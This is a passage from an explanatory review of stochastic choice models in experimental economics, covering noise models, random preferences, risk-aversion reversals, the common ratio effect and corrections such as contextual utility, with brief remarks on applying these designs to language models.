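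Carbone and Hey suggest that this happens because error is a by-product of how someone reaches a decision. A person who evaluates each gamble in one step can make an error only in that step. If they instead rank the outcomes, assign utilities, weight the probabilities and then combine them, they can make an error at any of the four steps, and the total error may be distributed differently.

Loomes (2005) writes in *Modelling the Stochastic Component of Behaviour in Experiments* that the nature of the random component of behaviour may be crucial both to interpreting patterns in the data and to choosing statistical criteria for preferring one hypothesis to another, and that researchers have arguably given it too little thought. Wilcox (2008) compared five noise models econometrically and concluded that, for predicting choices, the noise model may matter far more than the choice between expected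 utility and rank-dependent utility.

Conclusions about individual people call for caution. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, simulated people whose preferences and noise he knew, and who answered questions like Hey and Orme's. He then tried to predict how often each person would choose the safe gamble in 50 new questions. The true choice probabilities would explain 60% to 70% of the variation between people. Probabilities estimated from 100 answers per person typically explained barely 10%, even with the correct model. A person's raw share of safe choices in the first 100 questions predicted better than the fitted model. With so little information per person, a poor prediction doesn't show that the noise model is wrong, and some of the 80 people in Carbone and Hey's table may be misclassified.

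### What dominated gambles rule out

Fit is a weak test when every theory has adjustable parameters. Loomes and Sugden's remaining five questions provided a stronger test, because in each question one gamble dominated the other. The dominant gamble usually had a 5-percentage-point higher chance of the best prize and a 5-point lower chance of the worst. People chose the dominated gamble in 13 of 920 cases, or 1.4%.

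A constant error rate can't account for both figures. The switching on the other 40 questions implies an error rate of about 10%, which would have produced about 94 dominated choices. Letting the rate differ between people doesn't help. As long as nobody errs more than half the time, such differences can only raise the average error rate for a given overall switching rate, and with it the predicted number of dominated choices. Loomes and Sugden found that the constant-error model performed poorly in general.

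Hey and Orme's questions included no dominated gambles, which may partly explain why constant error did so well in Carbone and Hey's comparison. Carbone and Hey also describe a psychological explanation for constant error, taken from a 1980 paper by Steven Shugan, in which people keep comparing two options until their chance of being wrong falls below a level they can accept. They object that a person would need to know the utility gap to work out how many comparisons to make, and anyone who knows the gap already knows which option is better. That objection assumes that the person fixes the number of comparisons in advance. Someone could instead stop as soon as one option is far enough ahead. But if the required lead is the same for every question, that person errs more often on close questions. In the standard mathematical version of this process, the choice probability follows a logistic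 curve in the utility gap, so the revised explanation leads to logit rather than constant error.

Normal or logit noise that is equally large on every question fails for the opposite reason, because it predicts too many dominated choices. If the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, shifting 5 percentage points of probability from the worst to the best adds exactly 0.05 to expected utility, whatever the person's attitude to risk. For a logit agent to choose the dominated gamble only 1.4% of the time, λ has to be about 85. If the other 40 questions were all equally hard, an 18.4% switching rate at that λ would imply utility gaps of about 0.026, half the gap in the dominance questions. Yet the differences in expected value were mostly larger in those 40 questions than in the dominance questions. Risk aversion could offset the differences and leave a person nearly indifferent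 on some questions, but it is unlikely to do so on most of the 40 questions for most of the 92 people.

A random-preference model fits these numbers much better. It allows no dominated choices, so trembles have to account for the 13 that people made. If people choose at random about 2.8% of the time, they take the dominated gamble 1.4% of the time. Trembles of that size would cause switching on fewer than 3% of repeated questions, so something else must cause most of the 18.4% switching rate.

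In 2002 Loomes and colleagues fitted models to the choices of two samples of 46 people, each of whom answered 90 questions. The models combined random preferences, Fechner noise and trembles with expected utility and rank-dependent theory. The best-fitting model used rank-dependent theory with random preferences and a tremble. The numbers of people and questions match those in the 1998 experiment, so the two papers probably use the same data and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

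The 2002 analysis also found that people trembled less and came closer to expected utility as they gained experience during the experiment. Wilcox notes a related drift in three experiments (Hey and Orme's, Ballinger and Wilcox's, and Loomes and Sugden's), where people chose the safer gamble more often as questions recurred. He thinks a small fall in noise is the likely cause. Carbone and Hey's results fit this explanation. Their test significantly favoured constant error for 23 people and normal noise for 19 in the first session, and constant error for 10 and normal noise for 25 in the second. Two answers from the same person a few days apart are therefore not quite draws from the same distribution, although nearly every noise model assumes they are.

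### Noise that depends on the comparison

A defender of Fechner noise could deal with dominance separately, by supposing that people discard dominated gambles before weighing their options. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, designed an experiment that this defence doesn't cover. They also tested a more permissive assumption than those of logit and equal-variance probit. It allows each gamble its own amount of noise, as in Thurstone's general model, as long as that amount doesn't depend on which gamble it is compared with.

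The experiment had 138 student participants. Everyone faced a long shot, a 25% chance of £40. Half also faced a 90% chance of £10, and the other half a 65% chance of £10. Students chose between each of their two bets and eight alternatives, one at a time: four sure sums (£4, £6, £8 and £10) and four chances of winning £60 (10%, 15%, 20% and 25%). Each person answered every question at least three times, making 52 decisions in all.

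As the alternative improves, the share of choices that go to the bet falls. The more noise there is in people's judgments of the bet, the more gradually this share falls around the point of indifference. So if people judge the long shot with more noise than the other bet, its share should fall more gradually against both sets of alternatives.

The long shot had the flatter curve when the alternatives were sure sums, but both £10 bets had flatter curves than the long shot when the alternatives were the chances of £60. A fixed amount of noise for each gamble cannot produce this reversal.

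The curves pool many people, and three repetitions are too few to draw a curve for each person. To check whether individuals showed the same shift, Butler and colleagues compared how often each person chose the two bets against a poor alternative and against a good one. In the two halves of the sample, 72% and 74% of people shifted in the same direction as the pooled pattern, and 13% and 15% shifted in the opposite direction.

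Contextual utility, in which noise grows with the range of possible outcomes, explains only half of the result. When the alternative is a sure sum, the range is £0 to £40 for the long shot and £0 to £10 for the other bets, so the model correctly predicts noisier choices for the long shot. When the alternative is a chance of £60, the range is £0 to £60 for every bet, so the model cannot explain why the slopes reverse.

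Random preferences can produce the reversal with no extra assumption about noise. Butler and colleagues showed this with an agent that draws one of 20 utility functions of the form u(x) = x^r, with r between 0.1 and 1.5. The table shows why, using three values of r. It gives the sure sum, and the chance of £60, that the agent would consider as good as each bet.

| r | Sure sum equal to 25% of £40 | Sure sum equal to 65% of £10 | Chance of £60 equal to 25% of £40 | Chance of £60 equal to 65% of £10 |
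|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (cautious) | £2.50 | £4.23 | 20% | 27% |
| 0.8 | £7.07 | £5.84 | 18% | 16% |
| 1.2 (risk-seeking) | £12.60 | £6.98 | 15% | 8% |

As the agent's mood varies, the long shot's value in sure money varies by about £10 and the safer bet's by less than £3. When each bet is instead valued as an equivalent chance of winning £60, the long shot's value varies by 5 percentage points and the safer bet's by 19. A bet looks noisy when its risk is very different from that of the option it is compared with, because a change in attitude to risk matters most then.

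A model by Pavlo Blavatskyy can also reproduce the pattern. In his model, the odds of choosing an option depend on how far each option exceeds the best gamble that both dominate. Butler and colleagues had too little evidence to choose between this model and random preferences.

Loomes and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2010 experiment with more repetitions. In two sessions, 274 people answered nine choice questions six times each. For each of six gambles, they also stated the sure sum they considered equally good and the chance of winning €120 they considered equally good, giving each answer six times. From the riskiest to the safest of three gambles, the average spread of a person's sure sums fell from 4.4 to 2.5, while the average spread of their stated chances rose from 3.3 to 7.3, so whether the riskiest gamble appeared the most or the least noisy depended on the measure.

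Choices between one pair of gambles in this experiment are especially hard to explain with Fechner noise. Both gambles had an expected value of €17.60. The first gave an 80% chance of €22 and otherwise nothing, and the second an 80% chance of €20 and otherwise €8. When Loomes and colleagues compared the sums each person stated for the two, the first gamble had the higher value 41% of the time. If those sums reflected noisy perceptions of value, people should have chosen the first gamble about that often, but they chose it 3% of the time. Random preferences allow such a gap because both values vary with the person's caution, while every risk-averse utility function favours the second gamble.

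The same data give another reason to reject a constant error rate. On that pair, 89% of people gave the same answer all six times. Only 33% did when the choice was between a 40% chance of €36 (otherwise €9) and the same second gamble, which offers an 80% chance of €20. If everyone had the same error rate on a given question, that rate would have to be about 2% on the first question and 17% on the second.

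### Is the variation really error?

Economists still disagree about why a person's answers vary when the same choice is repeated. Under random preferences, each answer matches what the person wants at that moment, so an analyst who averages the answers is combining different preferences. Under Fechner noise, the person has one set of values and misperceives them. The experiments count against the simplest Fechner models, but they don't establish that each person draws from a fixed collection of well-behaved preferences.

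In the 2010 experiment, many people's answers were inconsistent even after the researchers took the median of six. One gamble offered a 25% chance of €84 and another a 55% chance of €36. For 148 of the 274 people, the median sure sum was higher for the first gamble but the median chance of €120 was higher for the second. Nobody showed the opposite combination. If a person's mood varies from cautious to bold but they rank gambles consistently within each mood, their median answers should reflect the middle mood and put the same gamble ahead on both measures. Loomes and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are intransitive in ways that no account of error can explain.

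That claim is stronger than their data support. The data would also fit an error that makes people overvalue long shots when they think in sure sums and undervalue them when they think in chances, and unrestricted errors can fit almost any data, as Haile and colleagues proved for games. But an error whose direction depends on the form of the question is hard to distinguish from a value that depends on the form of the question. Either way, utilities estimated from one kind of question may not predict answers to another. The finding also complicates the case for random preferences, since the researchers had assumed transitivity when they worked out what each noise model predicts. They argue that it is an even bigger problem for Fechner noise, which requires each gamble to have a value that doesn't depend on the alternative.

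A third possibility is that people vary their answers on purpose. A parent with one ticket and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the ticket to either child. Under expected-utility theory, the coin toss can't be better than both of its outcomes, but the economist Mark Machina proposed in 1985 that choice frequencies might reflect this kind of deliberate mixing. If so, a person who picks A 70% of the time may prefer a 70:30 mixture to either option alone, and the utility gap of 0.85 computed from that share wouldn't measure a real difference in how much they value the two options.

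Wilcox wrote in 2007 that the existing evidence gave Machina's idea little support. An experiment that Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva published in 2017 reopened the question. They asked people some questions several times in a row, after telling them about the repetition. A large majority still varied their answers, which is hard to explain by a change of mood or a forgotten earlier answer. The result doesn't rule out indifference, since someone who doesn't care which gamble they get loses nothing by alternating.

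The usual payment rule makes deliberate mixing hard to detect. When the experimenter pays for one question drawn at random, a person who answers A twice and B once has in effect chosen a gamble that gives A with probability two thirds. Careless switching and deliberate mixing can then produce the same answers and the same payment.

### Applying the results to other agents

Most of these experiments used gambles with small stakes and a few money prizes, and tested between 46 and 274 people, often students. They show which noise models fail for such people on such questions. If a noise model fails on simple money gambles, there is no special reason to trust it elsewhere. A good fit to human choices is less informative about language models. Random preferences fit partly because a person's caution seems to vary from one moment to the next, and the human data can't show whether anything comparable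 varies inside a language model.

Practice effects also depend on the agent. People made fewer tremble errors as a session went on because they remembered the earlier questions. A language model that gets each question in a new conversation has no earlier questions to learn from, so its error rate can't fall with practice. It also can't follow a plan for spreading its choices of A and B across repetitions, because it can't see its earlier answers.

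The designs of these experiments are easier to transfer to language models than the estimates. A researcher can offer a language model dominated options, or set the same two options against two different series of alternatives, without knowing what the model values. Butler and colleagues considered it impractical to collect enough answers to draw a separate curve for each student, but a researcher can easily collect that many from a model.

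## False conclusions about preferences that came from the noise model

Economists often sum up a person's attitude to risk in one number and compare that number across people or groups. They also use pairs of choices to test whether people follow expected-utility theory. Some well-known findings of both kinds seem to describe preferences but can come from how analysts treated error.

### Risk-aversion reversals

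Most of this work uses one of two formulas for the utility of money. Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) sets u(x) = x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or ln x if ρ = 1. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) sets u(x) = (1 − exp(−ax))/a. Risk aversion increases with ρ in CRRA and with a in CARA. Analysts usually add logit or probit noise and estimate the coefficient that best fits a person's choices.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, illustrate the flaw in this method with a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. Under CRRA, anyone with ρ above 0.19 prefers the $5. The table shows the result of adding logit noise with λ = 1.

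| ρ | Utility gap in favour of the sure $5 | Predicted chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.90 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 1.27 | 22% |
| 1.15 | 1.12 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 44% |

The predicted chance of gambling falls until ρ reaches 0.75, then climbs back towards one half because the CRRA formula compresses the utility scale as ρ rises. If ρ is above 1, no sum of money has a utility more than 1/(ρ − 1) above that of $1. With ρ = 5 that limit is 0.25, so the utilities of these two options can't differ by more than 0.25. The noise stays the same size, so it outweighs the preference. CARA also limits the utility of any sum, to at most 1/a above that of zero.

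Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other, whenever utility is CRRA or CARA and the errors are independent and identically distributed. As a result, two coefficients can fit the same data. In the example above, someone who gambles 25% of the time could have a ρ of 0.5 or 1.15. Estimates also have a ceiling. If a person never gambles, the best-fitting ρ is 0.75 even if the person is far more risk averse, because that value predicts the least gambling. Larger payoffs make this worse by lowering the ceiling towards 0.19, the value at which a person is indifferent between the two options.

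Apesteguia and Ballester re-estimated the risk aversion of 253 people from an earlier experiment. The average ρ was 0.66 under the standard model and 0.75 under a random preference model, in which ρ itself varies from choice to choice. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Nobody knows these people's true coefficients, so the comparison can't prove that the higher estimates are right. But the standard model's estimates were lower, especially for the most risk-averse people, as we would expect from the ceiling.

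The same flaw affects estimates of patience. Suppose one income stream includes a $5,000 bonus in year 5 and another includes a $6,000 bonus in year 10. Anyone who discounts by more than about 4% a year prefers the earlier bonus. The difference in discounted value peaks at $1,042 at a rate of 19%, then falls to about $150 at 100%, where both bonuses are nearly worthless. The flawed model therefore predicts that a very impatient person will choose the later bonus more often than a moderately impatient one. The practical effect is small, because with the payment dates in typical experiments the problem appears only at implausibly high discount rates. The two models gave almost identical estimates, 0.27 and 0.26.

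Wilcox had earlier traced the problem to what "more risk averse" means. By John Pratt's standard definition, if a less risk-averse person is indifferent between a safe and a risky option, a more risk-averse person prefers the safe one. The definition implies nothing about the size of that preference in units of utility. It does imply that, for any low, middle and high sums of money, the step in utility from low to middle is a larger share of the step from low to high for the more risk-averse person. Logit and probit instead use the raw difference in utility, which has arbitrary units. For example, if ρ is below 1, dropping the divisor (1 − ρ) from CRRA utility leaves everyone's preferences unchanged. Compared with dropping it, keeping the divisor has the same effect as assuming that a person with ρ = 0.9 is five times as precise relative to someone with ρ = 0.5.

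*Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that estimating each person's noise along with their risk aversion doesn't solve the problem. Its example has two people, Anne and Bob, with CRRA utility and normally distributed noise. Anne has a risk aversion ρ of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.5, and Bob has a ρ of 0.3 and a noise variance of 1, so Anne is more risk averse and more precise. Each chooses between a sure sum and an even chance of a lower or a higher one. The table shows how often each takes the sure sum.

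| Sure sum or gamble | Anne | Bob | Anne, stakes tripled | Bob, stakes tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, or 4 and 12 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 10, or 4 and 16 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 14, or 6 and 22 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

At the original stakes, Anne plays safe more often than Bob. Tripling the stakes multiplies her utility gaps by 3^0.2, or 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or 2.16, so Bob then plays safe more often. In all three rows, he overtakes her before the stakes double. Multiplying the stakes by k multiplies the ratio of Bob's gap to Anne's by k^0.5, which grows without limit. Halving the standard deviation of Anne's noise would therefore only quadruple the stakes at which Bob overtakes her.

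Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals remain even if Anne and Bob have differently shaped noise curves. Their proof replaces the risky option with a small chance of the gamble and otherwise the safe option. This makes both utility gaps tiny without changing their ratio. Any smooth noise curve is nearly straight close to zero, so only its slope there matters, and high enough stakes can outweigh any difference in slope. Reversals also remain if the noise varies between pairs of options, provided that similar pairs have similar noise.

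These predictions can lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion about who is more cautious. An analyst who saw only the choices at tripled stakes would see Bob play safe more often than Anne and still estimate that he is less risk averse. Sung and Wincelberg cite a 2017 experiment by Bruner as evidence that people don't follow the predicted pattern. In it, more risk-averse people were less likely to pick the riskier of two gambles with the same average payoff.

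Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of this criticism but argue that the critics demand too much. Greater risk aversion doesn't always mean a stronger preference for the safer option. Suppose gamble Y pays 10 or 50 with equal probability, and gamble X is the same except that a further coin flip turns the 50 into 30 or 70. Every risk-averse person prefers Y. But an extremely risk-averse person cares almost entirely about the worst outcome, which is 10 in both gambles, so they are nearly indifferent between the two.

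We can measure the strength of this preference by how much money we would have to subtract from both of Y's payoffs to make Y only as good as X. Under CRRA, that amount is 0.64 for ρ = 0.5, 0.70 for ρ = 1, 0.35 for ρ = 2 and 0.04 for ρ = 4. A noise model that accounts for strength of preference should therefore predict more errors from the most cautious person here (ρ = 4), and the mistake is using such a pair to measure risk aversion.

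This reply doesn't defend the standard model in the examples above, where the safe option is a sure sum. Keffert and Schweizer themselves point out that the premium does rise with risk aversion in such choices. When they assumed equal noise for everyone in a real data set, the individual estimates of risk aversion were compressed into a narrow range. With separate noise for each person, most estimates agreed with those from other models. Separate noise can therefore correct estimates within the range of stakes that people actually faced, but Sung and Wincelberg proved that it can't make predictions reliable at much higher stakes.

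### Careless answers that look like caution

Error can also create a false link between risk aversion and some other trait. Several experiments, including one on a representative sample of Germans and one on trainee truck drivers, found that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk averse. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) argue in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* that the link may come from mistakes.

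Experiments of this kind often use a price list. Andersson and colleagues gave a sample of Danish adults a list with ten rows, each offering a choice between two lotteries decided by a coin flip. The safer lottery always paid 30 or 50 crowns. The riskier one paid 5 crowns or a larger prize, which rose from 60 crowns in the first row to 220 in the last. Someone who makes no mistakes starts with the safer lottery and switches once, at the row where the larger prize becomes large enough. Researchers use the number of safe choices to measure risk aversion.

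Suppose a person would make s safe choices without error, but on each row has a probability e of choosing at random. The expected number of safe choices is

s × (1 − e/2) + (10 − s) × e/2 = s + (5 − s) × e

Errors therefore pull the number of safe choices towards five. A risk-neutral person should make two safe choices on this list, because the riskier lottery has the higher average payoff from the third row on. With errors, the expected number rises to 2 + 3e, because a slip adds a safe choice on eight rows and removes one on only two. A risk-neutral person who makes errors therefore looks risk-averse.

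Andersson and colleagues then gave many of the same people a second list. Its prizes rose more slowly at first, so most people should switch later. For example, two people could both have CRRA utility with a ρ of 0.3, but one never errs and the other chooses at random on 40% of rows.

| | Safe choices, first list | Safe choices, second list |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 3 | 7 |
| Chooses at random on 40% of rows | 3.8 | 6.2 |

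The careless person appears more risk averse on the first list and less risk averse on the second. If people with lower cognitive ability make more mistakes, the correlation between ability and risk aversion should be negative on the first list and positive on the second.

Andersson and colleagues measured ability with 20 puzzles in which people completed a pattern of symbols. The correlation between puzzle scores and safe choices was −0.073 among 1,756 people on the first list and +0.114 among 1,142 people on the second. The correlation also reversed among the 905 people with usable answers on both lists, from −0.120 to +0.084, so a change in who took part can't explain the reversal.

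They also fitted a model to both lists together. Less able people appeared more risk averse when noise was assumed to be unrelated to ability. That relation disappeared once noise could depend on ability, and ability then predicted only how noisy a person's choices were.

The correlations are small, and failing to find a relation doesn't prove that none exists. The errors may also not be random, because some people may like to switch near the middle of any list, which would pull their counts towards five in the same way. But both random errors and a liking for the middle undermine the claim about preferences. The distinction between preferences and mistakes matters for policy because people with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares. If they dislike risk, there is little reason to encourage them to invest, but if they misjudge their options, clearer information might make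 them better off.

The same problem would arise in comparing the risk attitudes of a large and a small language model if the small model made more errors and the questions were lopsided.

### The common ratio effect

The common ratio effect is among the best-known evidence against expected-utility theory. In the earlier example, many people take a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but switch to the larger prize when the experimenter divides both chances by four, to 25% and 20%. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) collects 143 versions of the experiment from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations.

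*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) argues that such data reveal little about preferences without strong assumptions about noise. The gap in expected utility is only a quarter as large in the second question as in the first, so people make more errors on the second if the noise in utility stays the same size.

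Suppose a person who follows expected-utility theory has logit noise and 80% of the time chooses the sure 3,000. The gap in expected utility between the two options, multiplied by λ, is then 1.39. The second question divides every probability by four, which reduces this to 0.35, so the person chooses the 25% chance of 3,000 only 59% of the time. If the errors on the two questions are independent, the person shows the common ratio effect 33% of the time and the opposite mismatch 12% of the time. An analyst who assumed a constant error rate would expect the two mismatches to be equally common and would take the excess as proof of a real preference.

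The direction of the bias depends on the amounts the experimenter picks. Someone who takes the sure sum only 20% of the time on the first question would take the 25% chance of 3,000 on the second question 41% of the time, which produces the opposite effect. McGranaghan and colleagues prove that in their model the bias disappears only if the person is indifferent between the options or both questions are equally noisy.

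Blavatskyy and colleagues' review fits this account. The effect was more common when the second question divided the chances by a larger number, which widens the difference in noise, and when the smaller prize was close to the larger one, which makes the sure sum more attractive. But some theories in which people really have the preference also predict that the effect depends on the amounts and probabilities, so this evidence can't show which explanation is right.

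McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked 900 people online for valuations as well as choices. A person might state the sure sum they value as much as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then the prize for which a 25% chance is worth as much to them as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected-utility theory, the two answers should match apart from noise. The answers did not differ systematically in the direction of the common ratio effect. The same people's choices showed how noise could produce the effect even in those whose valuations showed no such preference.

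Tests based on valuations can also mislead. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) prove in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that, under a broad class of noise models, almost any pair of average valuations is consistent with expected utility. A test based on averages can therefore find the preference when it is absent or miss it when it is present. But McGranaghan and colleagues show that when utility is concave and equal noise is added to it, as economists usually assume, noise biases the test towards finding the preference. That kind of noise can't explain why they didn't find it.

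Echenique and Tserenjigmid also object that the case against the choice data relies on one noise model. If people have random preferences and maximize expected utility in each choice, every utility function they draw ranks the options the same way in both questions. They should then choose the 3,000 equally often in both, and any difference would be evidence of a real preference. The objection has some force because random preferences with a tremble fitted the repeated-choice experiments better than equal Fechner noise did.

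They propose testing whether the option chosen more than half the time changes between the two questions, a test that works under both noise models. By this test, 41% of the 143 earlier experiments show the common ratio effect and 7% show the reverse. In the data from McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures are 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the lower rate of the effect partly to the choice of amounts and probabilities, since earlier researchers had mostly used values that tend to produce it.

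Pooling people weakens this test. McGranaghan and colleagues describe a population in which two thirds choose the sure sum on the first question and two thirds choose the larger prize on the second, although nobody has the common ratio preference. In their example, many people choose at random on the second question, but ordinary logit noise can produce a similar pattern. Suppose λ = 1, 70% of people prefer the sure sum by 2 units of utility, and the other 30% prefer the gamble by 12. Then 62% choose the sure sum on the first question and 55% choose the larger prize on the second. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that a test that allows for every such possibility would rarely detect a real preference.

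Other evidence suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation. *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, 2024) separates preferences from noise without assuming a particular form for either, and concludes that some people do have the preference. A follow-up, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), reports regular departures from expected utility that no leading alternative theory explains. Economists had usually read the choice data as evidence of a general human tendency in one direction, which the data did not establish.

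### Why more answers do not remove the bias

When the questions are lopsided, random errors shift the average, and collecting more answers only makes the wrong average look more certain. Researchers often treat random error as making an estimate less precise, which is right if an error is equally likely to push the estimate up or down.

On Andersson and colleagues' first list, risk-neutral people who choose at random on 20% of rows would average 2.6 safe choices instead of 2. The number of safe choices in that experiment had a standard deviation of about 2, so with 100 people the standard error of the average would be about 0.2, a third of the 0.6 bias. With 10,000 people the standard error would fall to 0.02, but the bias would still be 0.6.

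In the common ratio questions, the lopsidedness comes from dividing the utility gap in only one of the two questions. Risk-aversion reversals can arise even with a balanced set of questions, because the utility formula itself makes the gaps larger for some people than for others.

Symmetric noise can still lead to false conclusions about preferences. *Noisy Parameters in Risky Choice* examines noise in a person's underlying parameters, such as risk aversion, instead of in the utility of each option. It finds that even symmetric noise with a mean of zero can systematically distort how often people choose each option.

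In many experiments, people seem more risk averse when they choose between two gambles than when they put a value on each. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 323 of these experiments. It points out that the two methods can give different results even if preferences are stable, since one may be noisier than the other. Even under the paper's strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the experiments differed significantly, in the statistical sense, from what stable preferences allow.

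They then used richer data from other experiments, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. Assuming normally distributed preferences and noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of questions. Choices implied more risk aversion than valuations in roughly half of the groups and less in the rest, so the inconsistency remained but no longer followed the familiar one-way pattern. As O'Donoghue and colleagues note, a rejection could mean that people's preferences change with the method used to elicit them, or that the assumptions about noise are wrong.

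## How economists corrected for noise

Logit and probit models assume that the size of the error is constant in units of utility. Those units are arbitrary, which led to the risk-aversion reversals. Some economists have therefore assumed that the error is constant in other units, such as money, risk aversion, or the range of outcomes on offer. Others kept the standard model but estimated the amount of noise for each person, changed the questions, or recorded how long people took to answer.

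### Dividing by the range of outcomes

Under contextual utility, the analyst divides the gap in expected utility by the range of utilities in the pair before applying the logit or probit formula. The earlier example offered a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. With CRRA utility and ordinary logit noise, the predicted chance of gambling fell until ρ reached 0.75 and then rose. The table shows what contextual utility predicts for the same choice with λ = 5.

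| ρ | Utility of $60 minus utility of $1 | Gap in favour of the sure $5, divided by that range | Predicted chance of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | −0.03 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 7.1 | 0.18 | 29% |
| 1.15 | 3.1 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1% |

Dividing the gap by the range has the same effect as multiplying the noise by the range. In CRRA units, the model gives a risk-neutral person 236 times as much noise as a person with ρ = 5.

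The method works here because there are only three outcomes. If the worst has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, the only utility that differs between people is that of the middle outcome, v. The gap is then v − 0.1. A more risk-averse person has a higher v, so they are always more likely to take the sure $5. Wilcox proves a general version for three outcomes, covering pairs in which the riskier gamble has the same average payoff as the safer one but is more spread out. The proof assumes that the more risk-averse person is at least as precise as the other.

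The range has to be calculated separately for each pair. Wilcox tried five fixed ways of scaling CRRA utility on questions from an experiment with prizes of £0, £50, £100 and £150. Two of them gave the right order for a pair with prizes from £0 to £100, but all five failed on the matching pair with prizes from £50 to £150.

Apesteguia and Ballester object that contextual utility loses its guarantee when there are more than three outcomes. With four outcomes, two are in the middle, and the rescaled utilities of both rise with risk aversion. If the riskier gamble includes one of them, its value can rise faster than the safer gamble's. Keffert and Schweizer give an example in which the riskier gamble pays 2, 3, 8 or 10 with equal probability and the safer one pays 4 or 7. Under CRRA, the rescaled gap in favour of the safer gamble peaks at about 0.267 when ρ is about 5.5, then falls towards 0.25.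 With λ = 5, the predicted chance of choosing the riskier gamble rises from 20.8% to 22.3%. This reversal is small and begins at a very high level of risk aversion, but it shows that analysts can't rely on the guarantee when there are more than three outcomes.

Contextual utility also implies that experimenters who want more careful answers may gain little by raising every payoff, because doing so widens the range of available utilities along with the gap between good and bad choices. Wilcox suggests narrowing the range while keeping that gap the same.

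### Measuring noise in money or in risk aversion

Keffert and Schweizer propose a model in which the error is a sum of money. For a given ρ, the analyst finds the option with the higher expected utility and calculates how much money to add to every outcome of the other option to make it equally good. This premium then replaces the utility gap in the logit or probit formula. In the $5 example, the premium in favour of the sure sum is $1.60 for ρ = 0.5, $2.30 for ρ = 0.75, $3.50 for ρ = 2 and $3.90 for ρ = 5, so the predicted chance of gambling falls with each increase in ρ.

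They prove that the model avoids reversals for every pair in which the premium rises with risk aversion. These pairs include all choices between a gamble and a sure sum, and most pairs that experimenters use.

A simpler method adds noise to each gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum a person values as much as the gamble. This gives the same choice probabilities as the premium if utility is CARA. If utility is CRRA, it can fail because the predicted chance of choosing the safer gamble can fall as risk aversion, ρ, rises. Keffert and Schweizer found such reversals in 36 of the 40 pairs in the Danish experiment that Apesteguia and Ballester re-analysed. The other four pairs offered only sure sums. In one pair, the safer gamble paid 2,500 or 1,000 and the riskier one paid 4,500 or 50, with equal probabilities. The predicted chance of choosing the safer gamble starts to fall when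 ρ passes 1.67, which is within the range of realistic values.

To use the premium model on a language model, a researcher would need a good that they could add to any option in small amounts. Money works for gambles, but it is less clear what would work for descriptions of states of the world.

A random parameter model puts the error in risk aversion itself. Apesteguia and Ballester fit it in four steps:

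1. For each pair, find the value of ρ at which a person would be indifferent. In the $5 example, this threshold is about 0.19.
2. Assume that a person's ρ varies from choice to choice around an average m, following a logistic distribution, and that the person gambles whenever ρ is below the threshold. The chance of gambling is then P = 1 / (1 + exp(λ × [m − threshold])).
3. Add a tremble that reverses the choice with probability κ, which changes the chance of gambling to (1 − κ)P + κ(1 − P).
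4. Find the values of m, λ and κ that make the observed choices most probable.

For the 253 Danes, the estimates were m = 0.75, λ = 2.5 and κ = 0.05. At these values, the model predicts a person offered the $5 choice would gamble 20% of the time without trembles and 23% with them. For a person with m = 1.87 and the same λ and κ, the figures are 1.5% and 6%. The tremble is essential because four of the 40 questions included a dominated option.

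When Apesteguia and Ballester refitted this model to increasingly risk-averse groups, its precision, λ, stayed between 2.5 and 2.9. In the standard model, λ rose from 0.3 to 129, largely because it had to offset the shrinking scale of CRRA utility.

The method is harder to use when more than one parameter varies. The threshold then becomes a boundary in several dimensions, and the analyst has to calculate the probability on each side of it. Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, note that this is often difficult. When Wilcox let two utilities vary in Hey and Orme's data, he had to assume a special pair of gamma distributions, and he still left out a quarter of the choices because he had no workable formula for them.

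### Estimating noise and preferences together

Conte and Hey defend the standard model. They argue that the problem comes from treating λ as known, when in practice the analyst estimates it along with ρ. If λ can rise too, the ceiling of 0.75 on ρ in the $5 example disappears.

Apesteguia and Ballester's results show how much this helps. They estimated average risk aversion for the more cautious Danes twice, once with λ fixed at its whole-sample value and once with λ estimated for that group.

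| Group and model | ρ with λ fixed | ρ with λ estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious 50%, standard logit | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| Most cautious 50%, random parameter | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| Most cautious 20%, standard logit | 0.71 | 1.46 |
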